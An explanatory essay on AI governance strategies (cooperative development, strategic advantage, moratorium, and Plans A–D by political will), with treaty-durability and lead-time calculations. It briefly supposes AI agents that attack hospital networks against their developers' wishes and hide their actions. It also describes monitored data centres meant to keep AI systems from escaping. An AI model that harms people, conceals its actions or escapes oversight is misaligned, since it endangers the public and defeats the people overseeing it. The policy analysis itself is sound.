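If alignment needs four years (N) and dangerous systems are two years away (T), somebody has to delay those systems by two years. Planners are unsure of both numbers but can influence them. Better research methods reduce N, and a slowdown increases T. Cheap research agents like those Chen and colleagues tested could reduce N a lot if people can measure the remaining failures.

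### Three strategies

Most proposals for governing transformative AI follow one of three strategies, though their supporters do not always say so.

Under *Cooperative Development*, governments use regulation and partnerships with companies to keep trustworthy developers ahead. Those developers use their lead to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against biological weapons, before dangerous AI spreads. Under *Strategic Advantage*, one country or a small alliance takes control of its leading AI laboratories, formally or in practice, and tries to build aligned transformative AI before anyone else. Under a *Global Moratorium*, governments jointly stop or greatly slow development above a set capability level until safety research catches up.

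AI governance researchers have compared the three strategies by how soon AI will be able to replace a person in any job done remotely, and by how hard it will be to align:

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: current methods are enough | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if only a year or two remains | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
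| Moderate: experimental methods are enough | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with much more government involvement, or in some cases Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Hard: new approaches are needed, or nothing works | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative Development |

With more than 20 years, researchers can look for new approaches while ordinary regulation develops, so Cooperative Development is preferable even if alignment is hard. With less than five years, companies and countries have strong incentives to race, and cooperation may not have time to work. Strategic Advantage then looks better if the winner could align its system. If nobody could, it makes little difference who wins, and only a moratorium helps.

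Current forecasts fall close to the five-year boundary between the left and middle columns. Counting from the end of 2026, a forecast of 2030 belongs in the left column and one of 2033 in the middle column. This difference can change which strategy is best if alignment is easy or moderately difficult, but not if it is hard. An official who believes that alignment is hard can therefore choose a strategy without deciding which forecast is right, unless she thinks AI might be more than 20 years away.

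The researchers also start by treating the strategies as equally attractive apart from these two variables, which they admit is unrealistic. They consider Cooperative Development the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest, so the strategy that suits the most dangerous cases is also the one a government is least likely to achieve.

Each strategy could also make things worse. Regulation under Cooperative Development could burden careful companies and miss careless ones, and it may be too weak if attack technologies improve faster than defences. Strategic Advantage depends on a single project, so a misaligned system or corrupt leadership could be disastrous, and pursuing it may start an arms race. A moratorium would delay medical and economic benefits and carry some risk of authoritarian enforcement. A partial moratorium could be worse than none if it slowed only the most careful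 developers, because it would use up the lead that the other two strategies depend on.

### Moving from one strategy to another

A government may choose the wrong plan, so it needs to know how easily it can change course. Cooperative Development is the easiest plan to change. Officials can tighten controls step by step until they amount to a moratorium, or bring the leading laboratories under state control if a rival refuses to cooperate.

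Leaving Strategic Advantage is much harder. Arms races are difficult to stop, and a rival that has watched a country try to dominate it has little reason to trust a later offer of cooperation. A country that starts with a moratorium could later move to Cooperative Development, but only with care. If chipmakers keep improving their products while AI research stops, developers will have far more computing power when the moratorium ends, and progress could suddenly jump. Gradually raising the permitted level of capability would reduce this problem, which is called *hardware overhang*. Moving directly from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage looks infeasible.

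This is a good argument for starting with Cooperative Development when the facts are unclear, but it is weaker when time is short. A country that spends four years on cooperation and then learns in the fifth that alignment is hard may be too late to negotiate a moratorium.

### Plans A to D

The best strategy is of little use to someone who cannot persuade anyone to adopt it, so in 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorted plans by how much political will is available. Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt placed second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest.

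| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments make a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | About 10 years |
| B | The US government makes protecting American companies' lead a top security priority | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead on safety, without much government help | Part of a lead of 2 to 9 months |
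| D | Perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees at a company that does not take the risk very seriously | No deliberate delay, and a few per cent of the company's computing power |

An invented example shows how much each level of will might matter. Suppose there is a 15% chance that alignment needs no extra time, a 20% chance that it needs up to six months, a 25% chance of six months to three years, a 25% chance of three to ten years, and a 15% chance of longer. Plan D then gives enough time in 15% of cases, Plan C with a full six months in 35%, Plan B with three years in 60%, and Plan A in 85%. Each increase in will adds 20 or 25 percentage points, so even a willing company without government support could make a real difference.

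These figures assume that people use the time well. Under Plan B, a government might protect its companies' lead for military reasons and then refuse to let them spend any of the resulting three years on safety. A company under Plan C could do better with six months if its staff had decided beforehand what to work on. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises guidance for a responsible company in this position, including how its decisions should change if events differ from the expected scenario. The guidance is labelled a very rough draft.

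### A detailed plan for high will

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for a world with much greater political will. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies continue to train models, but under a shared limit on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level then spend several years working on alignment inside secure data centres, where people and other AI systems watch everything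 they do. Their developers do not have to trust them fully, because safety depends mainly on preventing them from escaping.

The plan therefore falls between the Cooperative Development and Global Moratorium strategies. Waiting also has risks, so the plan does not slow development further. By the scenario's estimates, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Hidden training would also get steadily easier.

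The greatest risk of going slowly is that the agreement collapses. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons for decades under successive treaties, but Russia suspended the last of these in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. If an agreement has the same chance *h* of collapsing each year, then:

Chance that it lasts *n* years = (1 − *h*)ⁿ

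If a deal has a 5% risk of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 10%, the chance falls to 35%. The annual risk must stay below about 6.7% for the deal to be more likely than not to last the decade. A government that signs such a deal should therefore begin the most important safety work at once rather than plan on having the full ten years.

### Work that is useful at several levels

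Some preparations make sense before anyone knows how much political will to expect. An older proposal, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, lists alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful but successful AI companies, and information security. It argues that these were about as much of a plan as people needed at the time.

Information security is probably the work that carries over best between plans. Preventing theft protects the company lead that Plan C relies on and the national lead in Plan B, and it keeps models from leaking out of the audited data centres in Plan A. Alignment research is also useful under every plan, though the best topics differ. Under Plan D, concerned employees need low-effort methods that busy colleagues will accept, while a ten-year agreement would allow work on new kinds of system.

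Supporting careful companies is more controversial. It may be essential under Plan C, where the outcome depends on the leading company's behaviour. But another strong competitor can also speed up the race and make an international agreement harder to reach. The more political will someone expects, the less they should value this work.

The older list leaves out most of what Plan A needs. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment to verify a deal would take one to two years to develop. Only an ambitious agreement would make full use of that equipment, so people who prepare only for low political will may never build it.

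### A country that gains will suddenly

Suppose the leading AI company is six months ahead of its rivals, and its home country has little political will to restrict it. A few of the company's staff work seriously on alignment, and the government funds some testing, so the country is at Plan D and loosely following Cooperative Development. Then AI agents shut down hospital networks in several cities. Within weeks, ministers are prepared to slow AI down. Specialists think systems that can do most AI research are 12 months away.

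If a measure has to be ready before those systems arrive, work on it must begin no later than 12 months after the incident, minus the measure's lead time. If the leading company also agrees to pause for six months, this deadline moves later by up to six months, depending on how soon its rivals catch up. The lead times below are illustrative, and the one for verification equipment is the top of the range given for Plan A.

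| Preparation | Lead time | Latest start without a pause | Latest start with a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency law | 6 months | 6 months after the incident | 12 months after |
| Register of large computing clusters | 12 months | At the time of the incident | 6 months after |
| Verification equipment | 24 months | 12 months before the incident | 6 months before |
| Strong protection against model theft | 30 months | 18 months before | 12 months before |
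| Competent testing agency | 36 months | 24 months before | 18 months before |

The new political will is enough to get the law and the register. The other three can't be ready in time if work starts on the day of the incident, however strong the political will and even with the pause, although extra money might shorten the work. The voluntary pause is therefore more useful than its length suggests, because it could give a project that started slightly too late enough time to finish.

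The government needs to investigate the incident early, before ministers commit to a strategy that is difficult to leave, because the best strategy depends partly on the cause. If criminals directed an obedient model to attack the hospitals, the attack is little evidence about whether alignment is hard. The government might then reasonably restrict access to such models, improve defences and continue with Cooperative Development. If the agents attacked against their developer's wishes and hid what they were doing, alignment looks harder, and ministers should consider a moratorium more seriously.

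Ministers will be tempted to go no further than Plan B, because the government can adopt it without negotiating with a rival. Plan B could provide one to three years for alignment work. But if alignment takes eight years, ministers should use the national lead as time to negotiate, and tell the rival government from the beginning that they are doing so.

To negotiate, the government also needs officials who can turn a leader's wish into an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". It describes this as a particular problem in the United States, where much of the senior bureaucracy changes every four years. Distrust between the countries could prevent a deal even if both had excellent agencies.

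Public anger may also fade before the equipment is ready. If the will to act lasts nine months, a 24-month project has to start at least 15 months before the incident to finish in time. Otherwise, the government would have to settle for a short interim agreement that relies on less verification and use it to keep talks going.

### Proposals that keep a path open

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to prepare for restraint that governments were not ready to impose. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

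More people probably signed the letter because of that restraint, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can agree that somebody should be able to. It also fits the problem companies face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief inside the industry that AI may soon have to slow down, but that no single company can risk doing it alone. Under Plan C, a company can slow down only until it has used up its lead. To slow down for longer, it needs its competitors to slow down too.

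The US government had already shown that it could hold back particular models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities. But a company can continue its research while a release is delayed, so this power is a poor substitute for the tools requested in the letter.

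In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Each step takes more political will than the last. A company can admit evaluators on its own, and Anthropic promised to do so, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Industry coordination requires competitors to agree, and global cooperation also requires agreement between governments that distrust each other. Starting with evaluators is sensible even if the later steps never happen. If the later steps do happen, the companies will already have some experience of letting outsiders check their claims.

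Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause a few days earlier. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. This is a strong objection to pausing alone, but it does not rule out preparing a deal under which both countries pause and each can check the other. The Center, a left-leaning research organisation, suggested that the two governments set up an emergency line for AI, define what kind of security threat would justify slowing down, and form a working group to compare their testing. By November, the two governments had taken up the emergency line and the exchange on testing. The definition is likely to be harder to agree on, because it could one day oblige a government to stop a profitable or militarily useful project.

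A RAND paper from May 2026 proposes five lines of effort to prepare for cooperation with China on AI, which may never happen. Its premise, as summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), is that it serves American interests to keep open the option of working with China later. A reader can accept this premise and still expect relations to stay bad, because a contingency plan takes few resources to prepare and nobody has to carry it out until conditions improve.

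Talks on safety can be risky. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test for hacking ability could also help train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help developers who are short of chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) judges each area by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It finds verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable areas, and an international agreement would need these first.

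Researchers can do some of this groundwork even when their governments barely communicate. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes research ties that survived the collapse of cooperation between the two governments but have had limited influence on policy.

### Does planning for low will entrench it?

Planning for government indifference may prolong it. If specialists offer ministers a cheap plan for a world without regulation, ministers may conclude that they do not need to regulate. The specialists can also get used to bad odds. One safety researcher who had described a plan for developers with very little support later called the plan objectively unacceptable. He wrote that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover is.

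Expectations about what is politically possible can also go out of date quickly. Amodei wrote in June that earlier, inadequate measures "have felt like all that was possible", but that the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly predicts that some ideas that look infeasible now will seem urgent in hindsight.

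Planning for high political will can waste effort. The *AI 2040* scenario relies on the strong assumption that the American government will make only good decisions. Plans also become fragile when every part has to work. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* identifies eight conditions that Google's 2025 safety plan depends on. If each were 90% likely and they were independent, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%. An equally likely and independent alternative for each would raise that to 92%. An international agreement probably depends on more than eight such conditions, so its supporters should spend some of their effort on alternatives.

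Whether planning changes the odds of high political will heavily affects which level of will is better to plan for. Suppose low will is 50% likely, and a year's work on a plan for it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if will is in fact low. High will is 5% likely, and the same work on a plan for it would reduce the risk by 5 points if will is high. The expected reductions are 0.5 and 0.25 points, so the low-will plan looks twice as good. But if publishing the high-will plan made high will 2 percentage points more likely, and the risk were 20 points lower under high will than under low will, that would add 0.4 points. The high-will plan's expected reduction would then be 0.65 points, making it the better choice.

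Nobody has measured how much a published plan affects political will. Supporters of *AI 2040* hope to have a plan ready when a crisis comes, and the history of policy windows gives this approach some support, but it does not show that a detailed scenario reaching to 2040 works better than a short draft law. A sensible budget would put most money into work that is useful at several levels of political will and some into the slow items that only a high-will plan needs, such as verification equipment.

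### When preparing for advantage closes off cooperation

Preparing for Strategic Advantage is the hardest to combine with other preparations, because a rival can see it and react. When one country strengthens itself for defence, another may think it is preparing to attack and arm in response, which leaves both less safe. International relations scholars call this the *security dilemma*. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring it and of making conflict more likely by emphasising hostility to China. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* similarly criticises his June essay, which treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies protected by export controls. His September proposal for global cooperation answers part of this criticism, but China's government may well remember both essays.

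Some strategists go further and predict that rivals would sabotage any country making an aggressive bid for AI dominance, by disrupting its training runs or damaging its data centres. Fear of sabotage would then discourage such bids, much as fear of nuclear retaliation discourages a nuclear attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. If that is right, a government cannot count on the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance, but it would still have to worry that a rival might attempt sabotage.

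Others think the United States can compete and cooperate at the same time. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends a dual-track strategy, partly because China will develop advanced AI even if it stays behind, and partly because the Trump administration likes making deals. An American lead might even make an agreement easier to reach. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China could welcome one because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. But the larger that lead grows, the more an American president would have to give up by accepting a tie.

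Chip controls can serve both purposes. They slow Chinese developers, which supports Strategic Advantage, and they produce sales records that inspectors could later use to find chips under a joint agreement. China has little reason to believe in the second purpose unless the United States says which controls it would relax and what China would have to do in return. American officials could write those terms now, while the United States is still ahead and has something to offer.
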